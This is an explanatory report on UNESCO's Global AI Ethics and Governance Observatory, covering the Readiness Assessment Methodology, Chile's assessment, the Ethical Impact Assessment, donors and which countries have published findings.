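# The UNESCO Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory

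## What the Observatory is, how it began and who runs it

The Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory is a public website of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. UNESCO launched it in February 2024 to show how countries carry out the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (the Recommendation), a standard that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. Most of the site's information about countries comes from national studies that governments conduct with UNESCO's help, using a UNESCO questionnaire and procedure called the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM).

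The Observatory's website has two main areas. The first, the Global Hub, has a profile page for each country and a set of global statistics. According to *Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory*, a guide to the site by the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), the statistics include reported AI incidents, national AI strategies, private investment in AI and AI patent applications. Apart from the incidents, these figures measure the amount of AI activity and are little help in judging whether a government protects people from harm. Readers need the country profiles for that and, better still, the country reports behind them, which publish the findings and recommendations of each country's readiness assessment.

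The second area, the AI Ethics and Governance Lab, collects research, case studies and policy proposals by experts from around the world. A Lab article represents the views of whoever wrote it, while officials, academics, civil society and business people take part in the process that produces their country's report.

UNESCO describes the Observatory as a "collaborative and information-sharing platform" meant to promote learning between countries. It is to host the results from every country that does a readiness assessment. This description appears in *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), a catalogue by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The catalogue lists the Observatory as a research project and database that started in December 2023, and gives no end date. According to Queen Mary University of London's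 *Professor David Leslie galvanises support for a global AI Ethics Observatory*, Chile, Senegal, Brazil and Morocco shared their results at the launch.

The partners had two additions under way in November 2024, according to *Global AI Ethics Observatory Expands to Drive Inclusive Governance Frameworks Worldwide* (Werner, 2024), a post on the blog of the auditing firm BABL AI. One was an open directory of civil society organisations that work on AI ethics and human rights. The other was an online workspace where members of UNESCO's expert networks could compare practices and draft governance standards.

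### What the Recommendation asks of states

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It opens with values such as human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, and diversity. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, privacy, human oversight, and transparency. It also contains specific provisions, for example that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not cede life and death decisions to them.

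The longest part sets out tasks for governments, based on these ideas, in eleven policy areas. Three concern how states handle AI itself: ethical impact assessment, governance of the technology, and data policy. The other eight are fields that AI affects: health and welfare, work and the economy, the media, schools and research, culture, gender equality, the environment, and international development.

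A readiness assessment includes questions about culture, schools, labour markets and hospitals, so running one involves much more than a ministry of technology.

The Recommendation is not legally binding. A UNESCO convention creates legal duties for the countries that ratify it, but a recommendation needs no ratification, and this one asks member states to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis". A government that ignores it faces no penalty. UNESCO's press release *AI Ethics* described the Recommendation in February 2024 as the world's only normative framework on AI, which is no longer true. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, opened for signature a treaty on AI that binds the countries that ratify it.

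UNESCO cannot compel anyone, so it depends on persuasion and practical help. Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation provides the basis for that help. It notes that countries are at different stages of readiness in areas such as law, infrastructure, science and education, and that their readiness changes over time. It commits UNESCO to develop a methodology, the RAM, that "interested" states can use to assess their readiness at a given moment. That wording means UNESCO must offer the assessment but no state has to take it. The paragraph also commits UNESCO to support a companion tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment (EIA), which examines a single AI system rather than a country.

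Few sets of AI principles came with a procedure for studying one country at a time. In a brochure from before the Observatory's launch, UNESCO went further and presented these two tools, along with the Recommendation's chapters on monitoring and evaluation, as something that other international instruments lack. That broader claim is wrong, since committees have monitored human rights treaties for decades.

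### From Prague to Riyadh

UNESCO has tied each step of this work to a recurring conference, the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI. The Czech Republic hosted the first forum in Prague in December 2022, as Media Rights Agenda's *Slovenia Hosts 2nd Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* notes, and UNESCO launched the RAM and the EIA there. There was not yet a public platform for the tools' results.

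The Observatory supplied one at the second forum, held on 5 and 6 February 2024 at the congress centre at Brdo, just outside Kranj in Slovenia (some accounts place it in Kranj). Slovenia's digital ministry organised the meeting under UNESCO's patronage and counted more than 600 participants from almost 70 countries, according to the Government of Slovenia's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Delegates spent the first morning sharing their experience with the criteria UNESCO recommends, according to the Government of Slovenia's *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant* (2024).

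Three people led the launch: Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences; David Leslie, director of ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; and Reinhard Scholl of AI for Good, the ITU's programme of AI events and projects. Ramos argued that governments had stopped asking whether to regulate AI and now urgently needed to know how, and that the site would begin to provide answers. Leslie wanted the Observatory to include people whom the international discussion had left out, and to publicise responsible practice so that others could copy it. The site still pursues both aims, Ramos's mainly through the country studies and Leslie's mainly through the Lab. At the same forum, UNESCO also launched AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a roster of specialists who advise governments.

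By the third forum, in Bangkok in June 2025, attention had moved to the bodies that would have to do the work. UNESCO launched two networks there. One links AI supervisory authorities, the public bodies that check whether companies and agencies follow the rules on AI. UNESCO had prepared some of the ground in a project with the European Union and the Dutch Digital Infrastructure Authority, which ITU lists for 2024 and 2025. The project had three phases:

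1. a report on the state of AI supervision in the EU and beyond
2. training and case studies, including a look at how the EIA could help supervisors
3. a consultation on how authorities should organise the task, ending in recommendations

A network like this is useful because many countries are only now deciding which agency should supervise AI, and a new supervisor has few peers in its own country to learn from.

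The other Bangkok network brings together civil society organisations and universities. Globethics, a foundation for ethics in higher education that took part in the launch, said such groups are so often absent from AI policy because they lack technical expertise, staff and money, and do not hear about opportunities to take part. Its representative, Daou, called this "systemic disempowerment" and thought it a bigger obstacle than political resistance. This matters for the Observatory because a readiness assessment relies on civil society to question the government's account of itself, and loses much of its value where nobody has the means to do so.

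Saudi Arabia and UNESCO hosted a fourth forum in Riyadh in September 2026, on the theme of better global cooperation on the ethical governance of AI. Gulf Times' *Riyadh to host in September UNESCO Global Forum on Ethics of AI* (2026) had announced it for 14 to 17 September. The opening ceremony took place on the 15th, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). UNESCO invited all 194 of its current member states, and the programme included more than 100 speakers, according to *全球人工智能伦理论坛探讨伦理原则落地实施* by the Xinhua reporters 吴 and 罗 (2026).

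Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, linked the Riyadh forum to the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held that July, which had called for every country to have a voice. She said the forum should turn that call into practical action. Her host, Abdullah Alghamdi of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, accepted common principles but wanted each country to fit its policies to its own priorities and culture. The Recommendation is voluntary, so countries can do this. But a government could also treat an inconvenient principle as a matter of local culture, and the Recommendation gives UNESCO no power to overrule it.

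### What the Turing Institute and the ITU contributed

Researchers in the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme designed the Observatory site's core components and visual identity and coordinated the involvement of civil society organisations, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024). The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity that funds work on AI, supported the project.

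The ITU's contribution is less clear. Both the Turing Institute and Queen Mary name it as a partner, and Scholl was on stage at the launch, but neither institution credits it with any particular piece of work. The Observatory's entry in the ITU catalogue lists its UN partners only as "UN". The same entry names the Turing Institute first among eleven academic partners, but this is weak evidence of its role in the Observatory, because the previous page lists the same eleven under AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. UNESCO seems to have used one list of friendly institutions for several projects.

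It is unclear whether either partner still works on the site. Werner described the Observatory as a joint project of all four organisations in November 2024, nine months after the launch. The Turing Institute has since reorganised around fewer projects, as its chair described in its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). The British government then pressed the institute to concentrate on defence and security, and a spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that it would "close, complete or spin out" many projects outside its new focus (*Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty AI*). In a later review, its public funder, UK Research and Innovation, set national resilience, security and defence as the needs the institute should serve and asked for a plan by September 2026 (*Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*).

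A website on AI ethics for a UN agency fits poorly with those priorities, so the Turing Institute may well have ended its part or be about to. The Observatory would continue without the Institute, since the site belongs to UNESCO and the contact person in the ITU catalogue, Irakli Khodeli, works there. But it would lose a research team with the time to redesign the site and recruit contributors from civil society.

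### Companies and expert networks around the site

At the Kranj forum on 6 February 2024, eight organisations also signed an agreement to build AI in line with the Recommendation. STA's *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI* (2024), a report by the Slovenian news agency, names Microsoft, Mastercard and Lenovo. The other five were INNIT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, Telefonica and GSMA, a trade association of mobile operators. Several of the best-known developers of AI models, including Google and OpenAI, did not sign.

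The signatories undertook to respect human rights when they design, develop, buy, sell and use AI. As UNESCO summarised the agreement, it asks for three things in practice:

- due diligence, meaning that a company looks for the harmful effects of its AI and takes timely steps to prevent, reduce or remedy them
- tests before a new system goes on the market
- further risk assessments after release, because systems already in use change quickly

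UNESCO's press release states that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their part, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text. The companies act on a voluntary letter of commitment, which is based on a voluntary standard. Their due diligence is to follow "domestic legislation", so the strictness of the duty varies by country. UNESCO's summary includes no deadlines, no published indicators and no consequences for signatories that do nothing. Outsiders can therefore judge the promise only by what the companies choose to disclose. UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, have tried to expand that evidence with the AI Company Data Initiative, a voluntary survey of how companies govern AI.

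The Business Council for Ethics of AI, which Microsoft and Telefonica co-chair, is closer to the Observatory's daily work. Its members have taken on the work of strengthening technical skills in AI ethics, helping to design and apply the EIA, and contributing to regional regulation. Companies know how their systems work, and developers won't use an assessment tool that is impractical for them. But the Council's role in the EIA is delicate, because the EIA is supposed to find any faults in AI systems and the makers of such systems are helping to design it. UNESCO's case for the arrangement would be stronger if it published the Council's proposals and identified which ones it accepted.

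Women4Ethical AI, which UNESCO started in 2023, is a network of experts who help governments and companies give women an equal part in designing and using AI. Gender is one of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas, which gives the network a stronger basis for its work than an outside campaign would have. The network also advises on the other areas, including labour and the environment.

More than 70 member states, a little over a third of UNESCO's membership, belong to a Group of Friends of the Recommendation, an open alliance that promotes its use. A state can join without having done an assessment.

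### Who is in charge

UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector, one of the agency's main departments, runs the Observatory. Ramos headed the sector when the site opened and was the public face of UNESCO's AI work, but she has since left. MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), a chart of UNESCO's headquarters that Japan's education ministry issued in April 2026, shows her former post and the equivalent post for natural sciences as vacant. The name of Lidia Arthur Brito of Mozambique, listed as head of the sector for Africa and external relations, appears in brackets beside both vacancies. She was evidently running the two science sectors in addition to her own.

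UNESCO intends to replace Ramos with someone who will oversee both the natural and the social sciences, according to its job advertisement *Assistant Director-General for Sciences* (2026), which closed on 12 May 2026. UNESCO does not appear to have announced an appointment. Whoever gets the job will have far more to supervise than Ramos had, and will have to divide their attention between AI ethics and the whole of UNESCO's natural science programme. A government that wants help with an assessment will rely more on the specialists below that level from week to week, but the Assistant Director-General matters when someone has to persuade a minister to begin an assessment or a donor to fund one.

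UNESCO's leadership has also changed. Khaled El-Enany, an Egyptologist who was Egypt's minister of antiquities and later of tourism and antiquities, succeeded Audrey Azoulay of France as Director-General. UNESCO's Executive Board chose him on 6 October 2025 by 55 votes to 2, and his term began on 14 November, according to L'Orient Today's *Egyptian Khaled al-Enany brings his 'fresh perspective' to Unesco's leadership* (2025). The member states had confirmed the choice with 172 of 174 votes, as Smedley (2025) reported for the UK's national commission for UNESCO. Regnér is also new, as Qu Xing of China was still the deputy in April 2026. Azoulay and Ramos, two of the senior officials who backed the Observatory in 2024, have therefore both left their posts.

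El-Enany took over UNESCO when it was about to lose funding. The United States, which had rejoined in 2023, announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. It contributes about 8% of UNESCO's total budget. APAnews' *Egypt's Khaled El-Enany elected UNESCO DG* put the expected cut at 8 to 11% and reported that El-Enany would spend his first 100 days meeting representatives of all the member states to plan for it.

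The loss will affect some parts of the AI work more than others. Outside donors pay for many of the national assessments, and the American withdrawal does not affect their grants. The website's upkeep is more vulnerable because permanent staff on the regular budget usually do the work of correcting country profiles, replacing old statistics and pressing governments for news long after a donor's project has ended.

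## How a country is assessed, step by step

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the assessment questions and, in an annex, a procedure for the UNESCO field offices that organise the work. Chile was the first country to complete the process. Its results, published in UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023), are good evidence of which questions work in practice.

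### The questionnaire

The team first answers five general questions. It asks whether the government plans to carry out the Recommendation, for instance through a national AI ethics commission, and whether it has chosen sectors that most need rules or guidance. The other three questions are whether people learn that an AI system is profiling them or making decisions about them in a public service, which ministries are responsible for AI, and what the main obstacles to AI policy are. Chile's experts named nine obstacles, including a shortage of money, officials' limited knowledge of the technology and a four-year presidential term that makes long-term policy difficult.

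The remaining questions cover five dimensions, divided into 22 categories. UNESCO's staff drafted the questions, and more than 20 outside experts then revised them in five groups, one for each dimension.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Legal | AI policy and regulation; data protection; data sharing; procurement; freedom of information; due process and accountability; online safety; public sector capacity |
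| Social and cultural | diversity and equality; public engagement and trust; environment; health; culture |
| Scientific and educational | research and innovation; education |
| Economic | labour markets; companies' spending on AI services; investment and output |
| Technical | infrastructure and connectivity; standards; computing; official statistics |

The qualitative indicators are the most useful part. Indicator 2.2.1.1, for example, covers whether the country has a national AI strategy or, failing that, other laws or strategies that affect AI. It has ten follow-up questions about the strategy's quality. Two are about whether a diverse team wrote it and whether they consulted academics, business and civil society. Three are about its content on ethics, human rights and any duty to assess the impact of AI before using it in certain fields. Three more are about whether there is a detailed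 implementation plan, a body in charge and a budget. The last two are about provisions for monitoring and whether anyone has assessed the strategy's results.

Chile did well on most of these. Its National AI Policy of 2021 had 70 priority actions, a budget of about US$32 million and a chapter on ethics, and thousands of people had taken part in consultations on it. But Chile had no mechanism for tracking whether the measures worked, which a simple yes to the opening question would not have shown. The country report recommended creating such a mechanism.

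UNESCO asks about the results of almost every law and policy. In Chile, usually nobody had checked. One exception was a programme that gave laptops to school pupils. The government's budget office had found no evidence that it improved their marks, their attendance or their use of technology for studying.

Many of the quantitative indicators are much less helpful. UNESCO asks for the number of AI patents, academic papers and Kaggle grandmasters per capita. Grandmaster is the top rank on Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions. Chile had one, or 0.00000005 per inhabitant. A second would double the figure, but the government still wouldn't know what to do next. Patent counts have a similar problem, since a country could hold hundreds of AI patents and still offer no remedy when an AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit.

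### The procedure, and how Chile followed it

UNESCO presents the annex as an example that each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget. The process begins with the choice of country, either at a government's request or after talks between UNESCO's headquarters and field offices. The danger is that a government agrees to an assessment without wanting the results. Chile's Ministry of Science wanted the results because it was already planning to update the 2021 policy and needed evidence for the new version.

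That account of the motive comes from Foresight Consulting (2024), a Chilean firm that published seven lessons from the project. According to Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology*, UNESCO had contracted Foresight to carry out the assessment, so the firm was paid for the work it was describing. Its admissions of difficulty are therefore more persuasive than its praise for the method, which deserves some caution.

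Once UNESCO and the government have agreed, the field office seeks high-level political support, so that ministries will cooperate, and at the same time sets up the National Stakeholder Team. Political support can end when the minister who gave it leaves office, which is a reason to involve more than one ministry early. Officials on the team can outnumber the outsiders who are meant to challenge them, because four of the seven kinds of member that UNESCO suggests represent UNESCO or public bodies. The other three are academics, civil society and the private sector.

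Chile's standing committee consisted of policymakers from different ministries, and outsiders contributed mainly through workshops. The committee first met on 4 August 2023, after the workshops of June and July. Foresight reported that its members struggled to coordinate and to agree on priorities, since AI affected all their ministries. Ministries that already matched databases to run welfare programmes were better prepared than the rest, some of which were only beginning to explore AI.

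The next step is to hire a local consultant. UNESCO may hire one for each country or one for several, depending on the money available, and a consultant with several countries will have less time to check each government's claims. The consultant need not be a policy firm. In India, the implementing partner was a law firm, Ikigai Law (UNESCO, 2026). UNESCO's booklet is inconsistent about who is in charge. In the main text, the consultant conducts the assessment with the team's support, but in the annex, the team leads and the consultant coordinates. The field office should settle this in writing before work starts, or each side may leave the difficult questions to the other.

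A national launch event follows, with speeches by senior politicians, training for the team and agreement on a plan with milestones. UNESCO also allows several countries to share one regional event. This saves money but leaves less time for each country's plan, the most important part of the event for the months ahead.

The team then has to collect the answers. When Foresight's consultants approached officials one at a time, the officials were busy and gave little. They became eager to talk when Foresight brought them together and asked about their work on AI without presenting the exercise as an evaluation. In its heading for this lesson, Foresight adds that policymakers like to share how they use AI "even if they are not" using it. So the approach that won their cooperation also encouraged them to exaggerate. A team that copies it should insist on document names and links, which UNESCO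 requests for most qualitative indicators anyway.

The team can hold a mid-term workshop to identify missing information and, if necessary, ask senior officials to obtain it. A team that skips the workshop may discover the gaps only when the draft report is due.

Chile consulted far more widely than the annex requires. The ministry and UNESCO chose six themes and held a workshop on each in a different region. Participants imagined good and bad futures for AI in Chile in 2050, then worked backwards to what the country should do now.

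| Theme of the workshop | Region | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Antofagasta | 33 | 21 |
| Democracy | Valparaíso | 37 | none listed |
| Government | Santiago | 38 | none listed |
| Health, education and security | Bío Bío | 32 | none listed |
| Regulation | Araucanía | 28 | 7 |
| Environment | Magallanes | 35 | 5 |

UNESCO and Foresight count more than 300 participants, including those in further online sessions. Foresight calls them all AI experts, but UNESCO said in its launch notice for the country report that they included members of the general public. Foresight warns that such participants are typically self-selected and may not represent society as a whole.

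Because people in the north talked about mining and people in the south about the environment, Foresight also concluded that views of AI differ by region. The workshops are weak evidence for this, because the assigned themes could explain much of the difference. The environment workshop was held in the far south, and the workshop on work was held in a northern mining region. A country that wants to compare its regions should discuss at least one theme in all of them.

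A concluding workshop presents the draft report to a wider group and introduces the EIA. Critics who first see the findings at this stage can correct errors but have little chance to change what the team investigated. UNESCO then publishes the report on the Observatory with a roadmap naming the institutions the country should create or strengthen. The annex sets no deadline for publication and no rule for when the government objects to a finding, so a reluctant ministry could delay a report.

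UNESCO calls the process cyclical, but a country is reassessed only if its government asks, and a government that has ignored its roadmap has little reason to do so.

### What Chile found and what it changed

Chile's country report found good internet infrastructure but weak legal protection. The data protection law dated from 1999, and parliament had approved only four of some sixty proposed amendments. No single authority enforced the law. No law required anyone to tell people that they were dealing with an AI system, or provided for oversight or compensation when such a system caused harm. The report also found large social gaps. High-speed fixed internet reached 69.5% of urban areas but 10.1% of rural ones, and men were more than twice as likely as women to be AI specialists.

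The report then made twenty recommendations and marked ten as high priority. They included passing the pending bills on data protection and cybersecurity, writing ethical principles into the rules for public purchasing, and helping municipalities develop their own AI strategies. The report assigned recommendations to particular institutions and gave timeframes, so it is possible to check later who did what.

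Chile presented its updated AI policy on 2 May 2024, together with a bill that sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. According to UNESCO (2024), the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the update incorporated the results of the assessment, which had been key to identifying gaps in governance. She told Indice Latam that the recommendations had helped the policy address cultural and social impacts, ethical principles, responsibility and transparency.

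Indice Latam goes further and reports that the policy incorporated all the recommendations. This seems doubtful, because the update was meant to change only the policy's part on ethics and regulation, while the recommendations extended to patents, job retraining and computing infrastructure. Some also needed action by parliament or municipalities, so the policy could only include a commitment to pursue them.

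How much credit the assessment deserves is also uncertain. UNESCO (2025), in a statement to a UN commission on science and technology, listed steps that Chile had taken "after conducting the RAM". The 2023 country report had already described three of them as under way: a technical standard for open data, a strategy for managing public data and a new version of the national data portal. A fourth, a cybersecurity law, was already before parliament when the report recommended it. The assessment may have sped up some of this work, but it did not start it. The case that it influenced the AI policy is stronger, because the responsible minister described that influence and the ministry had wanted the evidence for the policy.

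### Weaknesses in the design

UNESCO does not give countries an overall score. It states that it does not aim to rank them and wants them to exchange good practice. Foresight's experience supports this choice, since governments hesitate to take part when they expect to do badly on some indicators. But UNESCO also promises "comparative information" in the foreword, and the method is poorly suited to supplying it.

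Teams can use different sources for the same indicator. For cybersecurity, UNESCO links to a ranking on the blog of Comparitech, a consumer technology website, but Chile's team used an index by the ITU. The number of Chilean AI papers since 2012 was 4,103 according to the country's own AI centre and 13,627 according to the OECD. Both used the same database but counted different types of publication. If two countries' papers were counted in these different ways, comparing the totals would not show which country produced more AI research.

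Data taken from other sources can also be old. The Chile report gives total spending on research and development as 0.34% of GDP, and spending on natural sciences and engineering alone as 0.35%. The total is smaller because it is from 2020, while the figure for natural sciences and engineering is from 2015.

Other figures in the report are wrong. It gives the output of Chile's communications and information sector as 6.8 billion pesos, or 340,770 pesos per person. Chile has about 20 million people, so the total must be about a thousand times higher. A translator probably turned the Spanish *billones*, which means trillions, into billions. The report also ranks Chile 72nd in the world for data science skills, but its own chart shows that this was the country's overall rank on the training site Coursera.

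The questionnaire has a similar fault. One indicator covers companies' spending on AI services in industry code 62, which a footnote defines as securities and commodity brokers. A few lines later, the same code means computer programming. The footnote seems to use an old American classification by mistake, and a team that followed it would measure the wrong industry.

UNESCO lets teams leave questions unanswered as long as they provide enough information for every category. It gives the length of the questionnaire as the reason, and it hopes that gaps will prompt governments to collect the data. This happened to some extent in Chile, where the team found no figures for AI-related doctorates, job advertisements requiring AI skills or the share of employees working as data scientists. Better statistics on AI became one of the ten priority recommendations. Because two reports can omit different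 things, a reader cannot assume that a country is free of a problem its report doesn't mention.

The most serious gap concerns recent AI. UNESCO launched the method two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the questionnaire has no question about generative AI. The word "agents" appears once, in a question about certifying suppliers, and seems to mean intermediaries who bring AI into public systems, not AI that carries out tasks by itself. UNESCO also doesn't ask about severe risks from advanced models, such as their use in major cyberattacks or a loss of control over them. The closest questions are about remedies for harm and whether regulators or courts can demand information on how a system works.

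In Chile the workshops partly filled this gap. Participants themselves raised generative AI, in connection with false information and plagiarism, and Foresight credits the discussions with a recommendation for a working group on AI and culture. But a country shouldn't have to rely on a participant to bring up such an important subject. UNESCO encourages teams to add information it hasn't requested, so a team that starts now can write its own questions on these subjects, such as who in government can test an advanced model, whether developers must report serious incidents, and who would respond to one.

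UNESCO said in 2025 that it was refining the methodology as part of a project funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also paid for Chile's assessment. It does not appear to have published a revised version since.

### The Ethical Impact Assessment

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) helps officials decide whether to buy a particular AI system. A readiness assessment is not designed for that decision, though it can show that a country has no rules for buying AI. The main users of the Ethical Impact Assessment are public procurement teams, but companies that develop AI can use it too. In a flyer about the Recommendation, UNESCO justified its two tools by arguing that governments cannot regulate every aspect of AI without stifling innovation, and that risks can arise at any stage of a system's life.

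The first part of the EIA establishes whether the project should go ahead. The team describes the system and its purpose, explains why a simpler method or one without AI would not be enough, and decides who is responsible for what. It also plans how to consult the people the system will affect. The team must check whether the system is meant for social scoring or mass surveillance, which the Recommendation rules out, and whether others could adapt it for either purpose.

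The second part applies the Recommendation's principles, including safety, fairness, privacy and human oversight. For each principle, the team lists the safeguards in place and then the likely benefits and harms. It rates how serious, widespread, likely and repairable each harm is, and states what would justify switching the system off immediately. For example, an agency that wanted an image recognition system trained on its own photographs could answer most of the privacy questions itself, but would need the supplier to explain how the model worked.

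UNESCO wants teams to start the EIA before procurement, use it to choose a supplier and write the contract, and return to it regularly once the system is running. The EIA is more up to date than the RAM. The team has to state whether the system is built on an existing model such as ChatGPT, and the security guidance warns of attackers who hide instructions in documents that a chatbot reads.

Its main weakness is that it depends on suppliers. UNESCO accepts that buyers often lack the knowledge to answer every question and suggests sending some questions to bidders, who have an interest in giving reassuring answers. Publishing the answers would let outsiders check them, but UNESCO only encourages this.

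There is still little evidence of the EIA in use. UNESCO's 2025 statement mentions a project funded by the European Commission to pilot both tools in 18 countries. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes pilots in Peru and Paraguay. Peruvian institutions needed a method that suited systems as different as a farming tool and one for an energy regulator, and the Paraguayan pilot revealed gaps between the EIA and the country's existing rules. The teams asked for plainer language, an interactive online version and modules that an institution could choose from. The best evidence that the EIA works would be an agency changing or rejecting an AI system because of it, but the published record does not show whether any has done so.

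### Help from AI Ethics Experts Without Borders

Governments that lack specialists for either tool can turn to AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. UNESCO was still setting up this network when it published the RAM, and planned to use its members for all or part of an assessment. By 2025 the network had more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. UNESCO matches them with governments, and they advise on policy and draft laws, train officials and contribute to UNESCO's research.

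According to the ITU, the members include independent consultants, academics, civil servants and people from the private sector. This range is useful because a ministry drafting a procurement rule needs different help from a team checking a supplier's security claims. But some members may work for companies with an interest in the advice, so a government should ask about such ties before it accepts an expert, especially for an EIA of a system it is about to buy.

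## Which countries took part, what they found and what followed

### How many countries have finished

UNESCO's count of participating countries has grown from more than 50 in 2023, as ITEdgeNews' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reported, to over 70 in November 2025 and 80 a month later. A government joins the count when it starts an assessment, which can be long before it has anything to publish.

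In its November 2025 statement to the UN science commission, UNESCO gave no total for published reports. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which runs its own assessment, is clearer in *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026), which separates 26 completed studies from ten still under way.

The table shows the latest stage each country had reached by early December 2026, according to launch notices, government websites and UNESCO's statements. Some countries may be further along than it shows, because UNESCO can publish a report without a launch event or press coverage.

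| Region | Report published or launched | Findings made public in other ways | Assessment started | Report announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Chile (2023), Paraguay (2025), El Salvador, Uruguay | Brazil | | Cuba, Dominican Republic |
| Africa | Namibia (2025), Tanzania (2025) | Kenya, Senegal, South Africa | Ghana | |
| Arab States | Bahrain (2025), Egypt (2025) | Morocco | | |
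| Asia-Pacific | Bangladesh (2025), Cambodia (2025), Maldives (2025), India (2026) | Indonesia | Kazakhstan | |
| Europe | Netherlands (2025) | | Ukraine | |

At least 13 countries have published or launched a report, and some findings are public for six more. Two of the 13 are less certain. The evidence for Tanzania is a conference programme from the African IGF (2025), a regional forum on internet governance, which scheduled the launch for 29 May 2025. Egypt held its launch in September 2025, but the report was "not yet public" when Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* covered it.

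The true number is probably higher. MEA Tech Watch's *UNESCO releases global report on Bahrain’s AI readiness* (2025) calls Bahrain the second Gulf state to go through the process, so another must have done so earlier. The Hariri Foundation's *AI Reports Observatory* (2026), a list of AI policy documents, includes Colombia, Nigeria, the Philippines and Thailand among the published cases. It also includes Ghana and Ukraine, although CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* and PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describe only the start of the work there. The foundation also wrongly says that the method "scores" countries, so its list needs checking against the reports.

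UNESCO refers to insights from 28 African assessments, but the table lists only eight African countries, including Egypt and Morocco. Either UNESCO is counting unfinished studies or many finished ones have attracted very little attention.

Most of the reports with a known date appeared in 2025 or later, more than two years after UNESCO launched the method. It is therefore too early to expect a new law or budget in many countries.

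### Who pays, and who is missing

Three donors pay for most of the assessments. According to UNESCO's 2025 statement, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds them in 15 countries, through three projects covering four, five and six countries. Japan funds them in 24 (six pilots, "a further 12 countries", then six more) and the European Commission in 18, for a total of 57.

The Japanese figure may include some countries twice. *ユネスコを通じたAIの倫理分野の支援* (2022), by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the original plan. UNESCO was to try the tools in six countries in the second year, three in Africa and three small island states, then widen the group and work in 12 countries in the third, six of each kind. This most naturally means 12 countries in all, including the first six. In that case Japan's total is 18 and the sum for the three donors is 51, unless Japan later agreed to a larger project.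 Donors' countries may also overlap, since one donor might pay for a country's readiness assessment and another for its trial of the Ethical Impact Assessment. UNESCO could settle this by publishing the countries' names.

Only some of the countries' names are known. According to UNESCO, the first four countries the McGovern Foundation supported were Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* reports that the foundation later supported India's assessment. Namibia was in the Japanese pilot, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation. The European Union paid for the assessments in Egypt and Ukraine, but UNESCO does not say whether they are among the Commission's 18.

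Donors influence which countries take part. Japan limited its money to Africa and small island states, and the plan required UNESCO to consult Japan before choosing the countries. The European Commission also initially focused on poorer countries. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, EU Partner to Expedite Ethical Rule Implementation on Artificial Intelligence* describes a €4 million agreement to help the least developed countries write national legislation. A middle-income country outside these groups may have to wait for another donor or fund its own participation.

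The Netherlands took the second course. Its education and interior ministries commissioned the study from TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research. Few other rich countries have followed. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, do not appear to have published a report. Nor do Britain, France, Germany, South Korea or Japan itself.

As a result, the Observatory is most informative about countries that buy or adapt AI made elsewhere. A procurement official in Senegal could use it to learn from Kenya, for example. But the country reports contain little about how well governments supervise the developers of the most powerful models.

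### What the assessments found

The African findings are mainly about access and skills. In Kenya, 44% of people in urban areas and 17% in rural areas had an internet connection, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. UNESCO uses these figures to illustrate how rural researchers are disadvantaged, but they also mean that more than half of Kenya's urban population had no connection.

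In South Africa, 15% of people had basic computer skills, compared with about 44% worldwide, and 5% had advanced skills, compared with 7.5% worldwide. The gap is therefore much wider for basic skills, and a programme that trained only AI specialists would leave most of it unaddressed.

According to UNESCO, Senegal's assessment found that farming tools and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked badly in the countryside and in local languages. The example is plausible but hard to check, because UNESCO does not name the tools or say how large the errors were. UNESCO also reports that women make up fewer than 30% of Senegal's students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

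In Asia, the Maldives has the most detailed public findings. Plus.mv's *Maldives First in South Asia to Complete UNESCO AI Readiness Assessment* reports that the country had almost universal mobile coverage but weak fixed broadband. It ranked 177th of 194 in the ITU's cybersecurity index, and its data protection bill was still a draft. Researchers there published seven academic papers on AI in 2022. On the outer islands, 70% of schools lacked adequate technical support. Unusually, rural women used the internet more than rural men did.

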